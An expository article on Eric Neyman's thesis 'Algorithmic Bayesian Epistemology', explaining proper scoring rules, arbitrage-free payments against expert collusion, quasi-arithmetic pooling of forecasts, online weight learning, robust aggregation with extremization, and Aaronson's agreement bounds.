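# Eric Neyman's "Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology" on forecasting and heuristic estimation

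## The thesis and the ideas it builds on

Algorithmic Bayesian epistemology is the study of how to reason with probabilities when the reasoner can't use all the information that exists. Data may be missing, a calculation may take too long, or the people who know the answer may have reasons to misreport it. Eric Neyman introduced the name in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), for a group of problems that had interested him since early in graduate school. He defended the 385-page thesis at Columbia University in January 2024 under the computer scientist Tim Roughgarden. He put it on the preprint server arXiv on 11 March and posted a short summary the same month on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. A longer summary, *My thesis (Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology) explained in more depth* (2024), followed on 10 May.

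LessWrong curated the March post, selecting it for wider attention. The curator explained that Bayesian reasoning is a core topic of the forum and that the thesis looked like real progress on it, whether or not the results were ready for practical use. The curator had read only small parts of the thesis and singled out one idea, a link between how to pay forecasters and how to combine their forecasts. This was an enthusiast's endorsement rather than a peer review, but referees had already seen much of the material, since Chapters 3, 7 and 8 grew out of papers at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation in 2021, 2022 and 2023.

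The thesis has two background chapters followed by seven technical ones. The technical chapters are all joint work, four of them with Roughgarden. Neyman thinks Chapters 5, 7 and 9 are the most interesting. Chapter 5 is about combining forecasts in a way that fits the rule for paying the experts, and Chapter 7 is about combining them without knowing how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Chapter 9 is about estimating how a circuit behaves from arguments about its structure. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Neyman now works.

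Neyman's choice of subject goes back to his undergraduate years. As a freshman, he read Scott Aaronson's *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), the text of a talk for a high-school summer program. The talk is about the economist Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. Neyman writes that Aaronson may have inspired the whole direction of his research, and Chapter 8 follows up Aaronson's paper *The Complexity of Agreement*. A class on economics and computing with Matt Weinberg led to a joint project on paying forecasters, which became Chapter 3.

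### Bayesian updating and what gets in its way

Bayesian epistemology represents degrees of belief as probabilities. A person starts with a prior probability and, after seeing evidence, uses Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior probability. Suppose 0.1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive ten times as often in people who have it as in people who do not. Before the test, the odds that a given person has the disease are 1 to 999. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 999, which is a probability of about 1%.

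Now consider a patient who takes five tests. Neyman points out that Test B may tend to give a false alarm whenever Test A does, while Tests B and C may complement each other by detecting different sub-types of the disease. Suppose all five come back positive, and each positive result on its own would multiply the odds of illness by ten. If the tests are independent among the sick and among the healthy, the odds rise by a factor of 100,000 and the probability of illness is about 99%. If the tests always agree, as if one test had been run five times, the probability is still about 1%. The patient cannot tell from the results alone which answer is right. A complete statistical model would give the answer, but it requires the frequency of each of the 32 possible patterns of results among the sick and among the healthy, which a patient is unlikely to have.

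Weather forecasters face the same problem on a larger scale. They feed millions of observations into simulations of the atmosphere, but the United States has only about 1,000 automated surface stations and fewer than 200 Doppler radar towers. According to research Neyman cites, simulations do worse than historical averages when predicting more than ten days ahead. Denser measurements would help only up to a point, because no computer could process them all. When weather models disagree, forecasters also have to combine their outputs into one number.

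Neyman takes his tools from theoretical computer science, and in particular from an approach that researchers at Berkeley named the "algorithmic lens" around 2000. Researchers who use it take a problem from another discipline and look for the best solution that somebody could actually carry out, rather than the ideal solution that discipline looks for. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* is a separate program with a similar name. It responds to philosophers' long-standing worry that Bayesian theory is too idealized to describe real agents, using computable analysis, a branch of mathematics concerned with what a machine can calculate about continuous quantities.

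His model for this is auction design. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction is economists' textbook method for selling many items to many bidders so that the items go where people value them most. Every bidder reports their preferences, the auctioneer computes the best allocation, and each bidder pays for the loss that their presence causes the others. Computer scientists object that nobody can run this auction in general. With 30 items there are over a billion bundles, so a bidder may be unable to state their preferences, and even if they can, finding the best allocation can be intractable. Algorithmic mechanism design therefore settles for auctions that people can run and that secure a large fraction of the ideal benefit. In Neyman's subject, perfect Bayesian updating is likewise the ideal that practical methods approximate.

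Neyman describes the field, loosely by his own account, as Bayesian reasoning about uncertainty "under constraints that prevent complete assimilation of all existing information". The description is so loose that his survey of earlier work includes numerical methods for approximate inference, oil-field auctions, and a prosecutor who misleads a judge by choosing which facts to reveal. He concedes that examples may define the field best. He sorts them by four kinds of constraint, which organize the thesis more than the definition does.

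| Constraint | What stands in the way | Chapters | Neyman's view of earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | The exact answer takes too long to calculate | 9 | Extremely important, relatively well studied |
| Information | The reasoner lacks data, or does not know how the evidence fits together | 6, 7, 9 | Important, relatively neglected |
| Communication | People cannot tell each other everything they know | 8 | The most neglected of the four |
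| Strategic behavior | Experts answer in their own interest | 3, 4, 5 | Reasonably well studied, but too little for its importance |

### Paying for an honest forecast

The strategic chapters start from a simple transaction in which a principal pays an expert for a forecast. A formula called a scoring rule sets the payment based on the forecast and the actual outcome, and it is easy to choose a bad rule.

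Skylar, the expert in Neyman's example, believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with probability 20% and rainy with probability 10%. The principal promises to pay her an amount equal to the probability she assigned to the weather that occurs. If she reports her true belief, her expected payment is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54. If she claims to be certain of sunshine, she receives 1 with probability 70% and nothing otherwise, so her expected payment rises to 0.70 and she does better by lying.

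A scoring rule is proper if reporting their true belief gives an expert a strictly higher expected score than any other report. (Many authors call this "strictly proper" and use "proper" even when honesty only ties for best, as with a rule that always gives a score of zero.) The definition assumes that the expert cares only about their expected score. A forecaster who wins a prize only by finishing first may have a better chance with a forecast bolder than their true belief.

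Two proper rules are far better known than the rest. The quadratic score, or Brier score, is minus the squared distance between the forecast and the perfect forecast, which puts 100% on what happened. If Skylar reports probabilities x₁, x₂ and x₃ and the first outcome occurs, her score is

−[(1 − x₁)² + x₂² + x₃²].

Her expected score is now −0.46 if she reports honestly and −0.60 if she feigns certainty. The scores are negative, but the principal can add 2 to each without changing anyone's incentives.

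The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the expert gave to the outcome that occurred, here ln x₁. Skylar's expected score is about −0.80 if she reports honestly, but claiming certainty gives her a 30% chance of scoring minus infinity. With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only proper rule, up to rescaling, that ignores how the expert spread the remaining probability over the other outcomes.

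The two rules differ most for probabilities near zero. If a yes/no event happens that an expert considered very unlikely, the quadratic score is almost the same for a forecast of 1% (−1.960) as for one of 0.01% (−2.000). Under the log score, the same forecasts earn −4.6 and −9.2. A principal who needs to tell rare events from extremely rare ones has good reason to prefer the log score, because it encourages the expert to think hard before naming a tiny probability.

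Both rules belong to an infinite family, and one function describes each member of it. The expected score function G gives the score that an honest expert expects, for every belief p that they might hold:

G(p) = p₁ s(p; 1) + p₂ s(p; 2) + …

where s(p; 1) is the score for reporting p when outcome 1 occurs. For the quadratic score, G(p) is the sum of the squared probabilities, minus 1. For the log score it is the sum of each probability times its own logarithm, which is the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Both functions are larger for more confident beliefs, as one would hope: an expert who knows more should expect to earn more.

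Both are also strictly convex, meaning that they curve upward like a bowl. The mathematician Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that this is no accident. Every proper rule has a strictly convex G, and every strictly convex G yields exactly one proper rule. In symbols,

s(x; j) = G(x) + ∇G(x) · (δⱼ − x),

where x is the report, ∇G(x) is the gradient (the slope of G in each direction at x), and δⱼ is the forecast that puts 100% on outcome j.

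For a yes/no question, the formula is easy to draw as a graph of G, with the probability of "yes" on the horizontal axis. When the expert reports x, the tangent line to the graph at x gives the expert's score. Its height at probability 1 is the score if the answer is yes, and its height at probability 0 is the score if the answer is no.

For the quadratic score, the curve is G(p) = −2p(1 − p). The tangent line for a report of 40% touches the curve at −0.48 with a slope of −0.4, so it reaches −0.72 at the "yes" edge and −0.32 at the "no" edge. Suppose the expert believes 70% but reports 40%. Their expected score is 70% of −0.72 plus 30% of −0.32, or −0.60, which is the height of the line at 70%. A truthful report would have an expected score of −0.42, the height of the curve at 70%. A strictly convex curve lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact, so any false report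 lowers the expert's expected score. The gap between the curve and the line, here 0.18, is the Bregman divergence. It measures how much an expert expects to lose by misreporting, and also how much they would gain by learning something that moved their belief from 40% to 70%.

The same picture explains why G has to be convex. For any fixed report, the expected score plotted against the expert's true belief is a straight line. Under a proper rule, an honest expert's expected score always lies on the highest of these lines, so G is their upper edge, which can only bend upward.

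### Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds

A principal who pays several experts usually gets different answers. In another of Neyman's examples, a meteorologist must advise the governor of Florida on whether a hurricane will hit Miami, and three equally trusted models give probabilities of 10%, 25% and 70%. The obvious approach is to average them, which gives 35%. This is called linear pooling, and the average can be weighted if some experts deserve more trust than others. Neyman notes that this simple method frequently beats more sophisticated ones, which tend to fit past data too closely.

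Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For a yes/no question, this amounts to averaging the experts' log-odds, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". With this method, the hurricane forecasts combine to about 31%.

The two methods can differ much more than that. Suppose a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under Bed 1, sees nothing, and reports 0.04% for Bed 1 and 49.98% for each of the others. A second expert looks under Bed 2, sees nothing, and reports 0.04% for Bed 2 and 49.98% for each of the others. Anyone who hears both reports should be nearly sure the monster is under Bed 3. Linear pooling averages the reports, so it leaves Bed 3 at 49.98%. Logarithmic pooling gives about 94.6% to Bed 3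 and 2.7% to each of the others.

Neyman built the example to favor logarithmic pooling, which works there because both experts really did look. But the method also gives a careless expert something close to a veto, because one absurdly small probability drags an outcome down whatever the others think. Its safety therefore depends on whether the experts are calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which they give 30% happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Neyman cites 2014 work by Satopää and colleagues to support the view that logarithmic pooling typically does better than linear pooling on real forecasts.

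There is also a principled reason to work in log-odds, which is that they measure the strength of evidence. In the disease example, a positive test multiplied the odds of illness by ten, whatever they had been before. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the test adds the same amount (ln 10, or about 2.3) to anyone's log-odds. An expert's log-odds are therefore the prior's log-odds plus the strength of whatever evidence the expert has learned. If experts share a prior, pooling their forecasts logarithmically with equal weights gives the forecast of someone whose evidence has the average strength of theirs. But averaging is not obviously right. Two experts who each know of a positive result may have seen the same test or two different tests, and if their evidence is separate, its strengths should be added. Forecasters allow for this by pushing the pooled forecast further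 from the prior, which they call extremization.

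## Using scoring rules to pay forecasters and combine their forecasts

Every proper scoring rule rewards honesty, so a principal needs another criterion for choosing among them. In Chapter 3 of the thesis, Neyman, George Noarov and Matt Weinberg judge the rules by how much research they encourage. An expert who says "50%" without looking into the question may be honest, but the principal would rather have a better-informed answer.

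### Which rule best rewards research

In the model, a coin's probability of heads, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An expert has to forecast the result of a flip that will happen tomorrow. Today the expert can flip the coin as many times as they like, at a cost of c per flip. Neyman compares this to weather forecasters, who simulate the atmosphere between 5 and 100 times from slightly different starting conditions. Each simulation costs about the same, and the forecast chance of rain is roughly the fraction of simulations that produce rain.

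After n flips and k heads, the expert's estimate of p is (k + 1)/(n + 2). One more flip moves the estimate up or down by an amount on the order of 1/n. These movements average out to zero, but the expected score function G curves upward, so the expert gains on average from moving at all. The gain is about half the curvature of G times the variance of the movement, or

p(1 − p) G″(p) / (2n²),

where G″ is the second derivative of G. The expert stops when another flip would gain less than it costs, which happens after about

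n = √[ p(1 − p) G″(p) / (2c) ]

flips. If the principal quadruples the payments, the expert makes only twice as many flips.

Experts do more research under any rule when the principal pays more, so a fair comparison needs equal budgets. Neyman scales each rule so that an uninformed forecast of 50% earns 0 and an expert who knew p exactly would earn 1 on average. Suppose a flip costs 0.0001 on this scale. Under the log score, G″(p) is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)], so p cancels out and the expert makes about 160 flips regardless of the coin's bias. Under the quadratic score, G″ is constant, so the expert makes about 170 flips of a fair coin but only about 100 of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time.

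After n flips, the expected squared error is about p(1 − p)/n. Putting in the stopping point and averaging over all coins gives a measure of how imprecise the forecasts will be. The general version is the incentivization index,

Ind(ℓ) = ∫₀¹ [ x(1 − x) / G″(x) ]^(ℓ/4) dx,

where ℓ is the power to which the principal raises the error: 1 for absolute error, 2 for squared error, and so on. A lower index is better. For each ℓ, the three researchers also found the rule with the lowest possible index. The table compares four existing rules with that optimum, which would score 1.000.

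| Rule | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 4 | ℓ = 16 | ℓ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −√[(1 − x)/x] | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.992 | 0.962 | 0.927 |
| Log | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.951 |
| Quadratic | 0.905 | 0.946 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Spherical | 0.853 | 0.899 | 0.940 | 0.984 | 0.995 |

In the first rule, x is the probability the expert gave to what happened. Ben-David and Blais had used this rule in a proof about randomized algorithms. The spherical score divides x by the length of the forecast, treated as a vector. For squared error, the log score reaches 0.990 and the quadratic score 0.946, so the expert's typical error is about 1% larger than under the best rule with the log score and about 6% larger with the quadratic score. A principal who dislikes the log score's unlimited penalties therefore loses little accuracy by choosing the quadratic score.

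The ranking changes with ℓ because a higher power gives more weight to the largest errors. Under the log score, the expert flips every coin equally often, so the errors are largest for coins near 50%, whose results vary most. The quadratic score leads the expert to flip those coins more often and lopsided ones less often, which evens out the errors. As ℓ grows without limit, the best rule makes the typical error the same for every coin.

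The theorem behind the index holds as c tends to 0, but it gives no bound on how small c must be. In simulations of experts with higher costs, the researchers found broadly the same pattern. The results also assume a yes/no question, a rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike, and coins of every bias in equal proportion. A principal dealing mainly with rare events would need to weight the index differently.

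### Whether collusion can be prevented

A proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty when several experts can coordinate their reports and share their payments. Suppose three experts put the chance of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%, and the principal pays each of them 1 plus their quadratic score. If they report honestly, their payments total 0.28 + 0.50 + 0.98 = 1.76 if it rains and 0.68 + 0.50 − 0.62 = 0.56 if it does not. If they all report 60%, the total is 2.04 if it rains and 0.84 if it does not. They gain 0.28 either way and can split it however they like. Any shared report from 54.6% to 63.7% would also guarantee them a higher total than honest reporting.

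This kind of risk-free gain from joint misreporting is called arbitrage. A LessWrong commenter who had worked on geopolitical forecasting with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, found the term odd, arguing that the experts are only averaging their forecasts themselves and that the average is usually more accurate than any single forecast. The commenter's project had paid forecasters by their percentile rank, which seemed to remove the temptation to collude.

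Neyman replied that paying by rank would prevent arbitrage but would probably not be proper, because a forecaster's best answer would depend on what they expected the others to say. He deferred to the commenter on how much this matters in practice. He said the principal should care about collusion because, if all three experts report 60%, the principal can't see that they disagree, give more weight to a trusted expert, or learn who tends to be right. The commenter has a point if the principal only ever wants the plain average, since collusion leaves it at 60% in this example.

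The principal wants payments that are both proper and free of arbitrage. In *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, Chun and Shachter (2012) showed that experts who disagree on a yes/no question can always profit from colluding, whichever proper scoring rule the principal uses. Under the quadratic score, the profit grows with the square of the disagreement, so two experts at 20% and 80% gain nine times as much as two at 40% and 60%. Making experts compete, by paying each one their own score minus the group's average score, prevents the whole group from profiting together, but any smaller coalition still can. Chun and Shachter asked whether any truthful mechanism could rule out arbitrage, and thought it unlikely.

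Neyman and Roughgarden found one ten years later, in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021). A contract function is a payment formula that may depend on everybody's reports. If there are m experts and n possible outcomes, and outcome j occurs, theirs pays expert i

Πᵢ = s(pᵢ; j) − (m − 1)² s(qᵢ; j) + α qᵢ(j),

where s is the quadratic score, pᵢ is the expert's report, qᵢ is the average of the other experts' reports, and qᵢ(j) is the probability which that average gives to outcome j. The constant α must be either negative or at least 2(m − 1)²n. Only the first term depends on the expert's own report, so honesty is still each individual's best policy.

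The factor (m − 1)² is what defeats collusion. Take a yes/no question on which the answer is "yes", and let P be the sum of all the experts' probabilities for "yes". Leaving the α term aside, the formula is a difference of two squares, and it factors into

Πᵢ = 2(m − P)(m − 2 − P + 2pᵢ).

Given the outsiders' reports, a coalition's total payment, including the α term, depends only on the average of its members' reports. The α term ensures that changing this average always lowers the total under at least one outcome. Without it, two experts could still profit when everyone else gives some outcome a probability of zero.

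With α = −1, the three rain forecasters receive a total of 1.08 if it rains and 5.28 if it does not, whether they report honestly or all report 60%. The formula thus removes the reason to collude without reducing the total paid to experts who do it anyway. If they raise their average report to 70%, the total rises to 7.92 without rain but falls to −0.48 with it.

Neyman acknowledges that the guarantee is limited. It rules out only arbitrage, which means a gain under every outcome, and experts may still accept a gamble that they all consider favorable. Suppose the same three experts all report a 0% chance of rain. Their total payment becomes 18 if it rains and −3 if it does not. The expert who believes 40% expects the group to receive 5.4, compared with 3.6 from honest reports, and the other two expect an even larger improvement. Neyman calls this expected arbitrage. He proves that whenever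 it exists, the experts can share the money so that each expects a personal gain. For three or more experts, he leaves open whether any proper payment formula avoids it.

In *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, Edwards (2024) claims to have answered the question by randomizing. One of his two schemes pairs the experts at random and pays each their quadratic score minus their partner's. But the proof considers only colluders who are paired with each other. Suppose two of four experts believe the chance of rain is 40% and 60%, and both report 50%. If they are paired with each other, they lose nothing. If they are paired with the other two, which happens two times in three, their joint payment rises by 0.04 whether or not it rains. The other scheme arranges the experts in a random ring and subtracts a neighbor's score. Averaged over the random draws, both schemes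 pay each expert their own score minus the mean score of the others. That is a multiple of the competitive rule that Chun and Shachter had already shown allows arbitrage. No other answer seems to have appeared on arXiv, so the question is probably still open as of December 2026.

### Matching the average to the payment

Under the quadratic score, the colluders did well by reporting their average. Under other rules, they do better with a different compromise, and the formula for it is also useful to an honest principal. Neyman and Roughgarden base Chapter 5 on this formula and argue that the way to combine forecasts should depend on the rule used to pay for them.

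Let g be the gradient of G. For a yes/no question, g(p) is simply the slope of G at p, which equals the expert's score if the answer is "yes" minus their score if it is "no". It measures how much the expert has riding on the result. Quasi-arithmetic pooling, or QA pooling, averages these stakes instead of the probabilities. The pooled forecast p* is the one that satisfies

g(p*) = w₁ g(p₁) + w₂ g(p₂) + … + wₘ g(pₘ),

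where the weights w₁ to wₘ add up to 1.

For the quadratic score, G is the sum of the squared probabilities minus 1, so each component of g is twice a probability. The twos cancel, and p* is the weighted average of the forecasts. For the log score, each component of g is 1 plus the logarithm of a probability. Adding the same number to every component makes no difference, because the probabilities have a fixed sum, so averaging the logarithms gives the rescaled geometric mean of the forecasts. The two best-known scoring rules lead to the two best-known pooling methods, linear and logarithmic, and Neyman believes nobody had noticed this before.

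The correspondence between scoring rules and pooling methods makes practical sense. Suppose one weather model gives a major hurricane a 0.1% chance of arriving and another gives it 20%. With equal weights, linear pooling produces about 10%, which might justify an evacuation, while logarithmic pooling produces about 1.6%, which might justify only some preparations. Since the log score makes experts careful with tiny probabilities, a forecast of 0.1% should count for more. A political consultant looking for close races cares little about tiny probabilities and could reasonably use the quadratic score and a plain average.

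The chapter's main theorem gives a firmer justification for QA pooling. Suppose an agent will be paid for a forecast under a proper scoring rule s. Knowing little about the subject, the agent hires experts and pays each one their score under s, multiplied by their weight. The agent's profit may depend on the outcome. The QA pool is the only report that maximizes the agent's worst-case profit, and the profit is the same under every outcome to which the pool assigns positive probability. That profit is positive unless all the experts agree.

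The tangent-line picture of scoring rules shows why. Each expert's score lies on a line tangent to the curve G at their report. The weighted average of these lines is another line, which lies below the curve and gives the agent's payout. If this line is moved up until it touches the curve, the point of contact is p*, and the distance moved is the guaranteed profit. No other report can do better under every outcome, because an expert who believed p* would then prefer that report to p*, and the rule would not be proper.

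In the rain example with equal weights, the agent reports 60% and makes a profit of about 0.093 whether or not it rains, a third of what the three colluders gained together. In the hurricane example under the log score, reporting the pooled forecast of 1.6% guarantees a profit of about 0.096. Reporting 10% instead would yield a profit of 1.96 if the hurricane came but only 0.006 if it did not.

Neyman gives two further arguments for the method. For yes/no questions, he shows that QA pools are the only pooling methods that satisfy certain natural conditions, such as that the order of the experts doesn't matter and that pooling experts who agree leaves their forecast unchanged. He also uses the method to define overconfidence. Forecasters are overconfident if they expect a higher score than they get. Under mild conditions, this is true exactly when they would have scored better by pooling all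 their forecasts with a neutral one.

Still, p* may differ from the probability that a fully informed person would reach. The profit guarantee compares the agent with an expert picked at random according to the weights, which is a modest standard. QA pooling also does not adjust for experts having separate evidence.

### Learning how much weight each expert deserves

QA pooling requires weights, and a principal may not know in advance which experts to trust. Neyman and Roughgarden study a principal who makes T forecasts in a row. Each time, the principal chooses the weights before seeing the experts' reports, then receives the score of the pooled forecast. They measure success by regret, the gap between the principal's total score and the total score of the best fixed weights in hindsight. This benchmark is demanding because a well-weighted pool can beat every individual expert.

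The key fact is that the score of a QA pool is a concave function of the weights: mixing two sets of weights never does worse than the corresponding average of their scores. The principal can therefore use gradient descent. They start with equal weights and, after each outcome, shift them a little in the direction that would have improved the score. If the score is bounded, the regret is at most

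3M √m √T,

where m is the number of experts and M is an upper limit on the length of g. This holds even if an adversary picks all the forecasts and outcomes. (The rule must also meet a technical condition, which every continuous rule for yes/no questions satisfies.) Concavity can fail if the pooling method doesn't match the scoring rule, for example when the principal pools logarithmically but receives a quadratic score.

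Because the bound grows more slowly than T, the average regret per forecast shrinks toward zero, but slowly. For the quadratic score, M can be 2, so with four experts the bound is 12√T. After 10,000 forecasts, the bound still allows an average shortfall of up to 0.12 on a score that ranges from −2 to 0. This is a worst-case limit, and a principal who faces no adversary may do much better.

The guarantee fails for the log score because that score has no lower limit. Suppose the principal gives the first of two experts a weight w of at least one half. An adversary can make that expert assign a probability of e^(−T) to the outcome that occurs, while the second expert assigns it 50%. The pooled probability is then about e^(−wT), so the principal loses at least T/2 in a single round. If the second expert is perfect from then on, the principal can never recover that loss, and the average regret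 does not shrink.

Chapter 6 repairs this by assuming that the experts are calibrated. The adversary may still decide how the experts' forecasts relate to one another and to the outcome, but catastrophic errors become too rare to matter much on average. Neyman and Roughgarden use a variant of gradient descent called online mirror descent, which changes small weights more cautiously. Its expected regret is of order

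m^((3 − β)/2) n √T log T,

where n is the number of outcomes and β is a setting that the principal can choose anywhere between 0 and 1/2. This is only slightly worse in T than the bound for bounded scores. They also show that no version of mirror descent with a constant step size can improve on order √T.

How much this helps depends on whether real forecasters are calibrated. Neyman cites evidence that modern neural networks often are, which would make the method suitable for combining the outputs of several AI models. The same bound holds for imperfectly calibrated experts, as long as none of them understates the probability of any outcome by more than some constant factor. But an expert who occasionally assigns zero probability to something that then happens fails even this weaker condition.

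## Combining forecasts and reaching agreement when information overlaps

Even with well-chosen weights, an average of forecasts can stay too close to the prior. Neyman illustrates this with the coin of unknown bias from Chapter 3. Two experts each see one flip come up heads and estimate the probability of heads at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the principal should also say 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the right answer is 3/4. Any weighted average of the two reports gives 2/3 in both cases.

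Adding up the strength of the evidence, as in the disease example, would overstate the chance of heads. Each report doubles the odds that the next flip is heads from 1:1 to 2:1, so adding the two in log-odds gives 4:1, or 80%. But two flips are not entirely separate evidence about a third, because all three depend on the coin's unknown bias. The right answer depends on how the experts' evidence overlaps, which can't be determined from their forecasts alone.

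### Substitutes and complements

An information structure fully describes the overlap. It consists of the possible states of the world and their probabilities, a signal for each expert that depends on the state, and the quantity Y that everyone wants to estimate. When the experts see different flips, the possible results are two heads, two tails, or one of each. Each has probability 1/3, and the best estimates of the coin's bias are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/2 respectively. When they see the same flip, heads and tails are equally likely, and the best estimates are 2/3 and 1/3.

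The value of a signal is the amount by which it reduces the expected squared error. For two different flips, the first is worth 1/36 and the second adds only 1/72, half as much. If both experts saw the same flip, the second report adds nothing. Such signals are informational substitutes: each is worth less to somebody who already knows the other. The basic version of the condition, which Neyman takes from Chen and Waggoner, is

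v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ≤ v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)

for every set of signals A, every smaller set B inside it, and every signal i outside A, where v is the value of knowing a whole set.

Signals can also be complements. Suppose Alice and Bob each receive a random bit, and Y is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Either bit alone leaves the best estimate of Y at 1/2 and doesn't reduce the expected squared error, but both together reveal Y exactly and reduce the error by 1/4.

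### The best guarantee in the worst case

In Chapter 7, Neyman and Roughgarden consider a principal who doesn't know the information structure. They look for the method with the best guarantee across a broad class of structures, an approach known as robust aggregation. They grade each method by the share of the possible improvement over the prior it achieves. A grade of 0 means the method does no better than the prior, and 1 means it does as well as someone who knows every expert's signal.

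Without any assumptions, no method can guarantee more than 0. In the XOR example both experts always report 1/2, so the principal learns nothing from them.

The basic substitutes condition helps only a little. With m experts, a principal who trusts one at random gets at least 1/m of the available improvement, and no method can guarantee more. For two experts, suppose a public coin toss decides whether both learn the answer to a yes/no question or each receives one of the XOR bits. On average, the first signal provides half of the available improvement and the second adds the other half, so the condition just holds. But half the time both experts report 50%, and no formula can recover the answer from those reports.

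Neyman and Roughgarden therefore introduce a stricter condition, projective substitutes. Take any two groups of experts, A and B, and ask group B to predict the estimate that group A would reach by pooling its signals. Then tell both groups the signal of some expert i. The condition requires that this never makes B's prediction less accurate on average:

E[(Y_A − Y_A→B)²] ≥ E[(Y_A∪{i} − Y_A∪{i}→B∪{i})²],

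where Y_A is group A's estimate and Y_A→B is group B's best prediction of it. XOR fails the test. Bob can predict Alice's estimate perfectly at first, because it is always 1/2. Once she hears his bit she knows the answer, and he can no longer predict what she thinks. The condition does hold whenever Y is a sum of independent pieces of evidence, however the experts share those pieces among themselves.

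Under projective substitutes, the guaranteed shares are as follows.

| Experts | Random expert | Plain average | Upper limit without the prior | Extremized average | Upper limit with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 70.6% | 70.6% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 52.0% | 55.6% | 59.6% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 40.9% | 43.8% | 48.8% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 20.0% | 33.6% | 36.0% | 41.2% | 55.6% |
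| 6 | 16.7% | 28.5% | 30.6% | 35.6% | 49.0% |
| 7 | 14.3% | 24.8% | 26.5% | 31.4% | 43.8% |

Plain averaging is close to the best a principal can do without knowing the prior. The squared error of an average equals the experts' mean squared error minus a term that grows with their disagreement, so averaging removes a lot of error when the forecasts are far apart. When they are close together, the substitutes condition implies that they already improve on the prior by a fair margin.

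A principal who knows the prior can do better by extremizing the average. With three or more experts, the extremized average has a better guarantee than any method can achieve without knowing the prior. When the number of experts m is large, that guarantee is about 2.6/m, compared with about 1.87/m for the plain average.

These shares shrink quickly as the group grows, mostly because information is lost when each expert reduces their evidence to one number. Suppose each expert knows one private piece of evidence and one piece that everybody has, all equally important, and reports the sum of the two. The principal would like to count the common piece once and add up all the private ones, but can't separate them. Even if the principal knows the whole information structure, the best possible share with m experts is 4m/(m + 1)², which is less than 4% for 100 experts.

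### How far to extremize

The method behind the table's extremized column multiplies the average forecast's distance from the prior by a factor d:

combined forecast = prior + d × (average − prior),

d = m(√(3m² − 3m + 1) − 2) / (m² − m − 1).

The factor is about 1.29 for two experts, 1.42 for three, 1.53 for five and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of experts grows.

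Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and two weather websites put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and 70%. The average is 65%, which is 35 points above the prior. Multiplying 35 by 1.29 gives about 45, so the combined forecast is about 75%. This is a compromise between two cases. If one website had all of the other's information, its own forecast would be right, whereas if their evidence were independent given whether it rains, the right answer would be about 89%. In the coin example, the formula gives 71.5%, which is between the 66.7% that is right for one shared flip and the 75% that is right for two flips.

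The guarantee covers estimates of any real number under squared error, and the formula can produce invalid probabilities. If both websites forecast 90%, it would give about 107%. Extremizing in log-odds avoids this, but Neyman leaves open whether that method has a comparable guarantee.

Forecasters were extremizing before this theory existed. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues got good results on real forecasts by doubling the average shift in log-odds, which gives each of m experts' evidence a weight of 2/m. The weight is 1 for two experts, which treats their evidence as wholly separate and gives the 89% above, and 1/5 for ten experts. Jaime Sevilla later tested the chapter's own method on data from the forecasting site Metaculus and found that it worked well.

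There are also good explanations for why extremizing helps. Baron and colleagues pointed out that sensible forecasters hold back because others may know something they don't, and averaging their forecasts doesn't reduce that caution. Satopää and Ungar showed that the average forecast varies too little.

This evidence supports extremizing in general more strongly than it supports any particular factor. Neyman's factor protects against the worst case, but a principal with a long record of past forecasts might fit a better one, at some risk of overfitting. The formula also needs a prior that the experts share. For a rain forecast, the prior can be how often it rains, but an unprecedented event may have no obvious prior.

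### When agreement means accuracy

Experts who can talk to each other may not need a formula to combine their forecasts. If the two coin-watchers know they saw different flips, each can move to 3/4 as soon as they hear the other's estimate.

Aumann's theorem of 1976 concerns two people who start from the same prior and then learn different things. If their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then the estimates must be equal. The theorem doesn't limit how many messages it takes to reach agreement, but Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) gives a bound for approximate agreement. If the two people take turns stating their estimates and updating on what they hear, they will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. For example, coming within ten percentage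 points with at least 90% probability takes at most on the order of 1,000 messages, no matter how much each person knows.

The messages can be very short. The protocol uses an imaginary bystander, Charlie, who hears the conversation but has no other information. Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's estimate, so on each turn the speaker only has to say whether their own estimate is well above it, well below it, or about the same. As long as Alice's and Bob's estimates are far apart, their messages keep reducing Charlie's error. That error cannot fall below zero, so their estimates must eventually become close.

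But they may agree on a bad answer. In the XOR example, both start at 50%, so they already agree, and they will never learn whether the answer is 0 or 1 by repeating their estimates, even though their combined information determines it.

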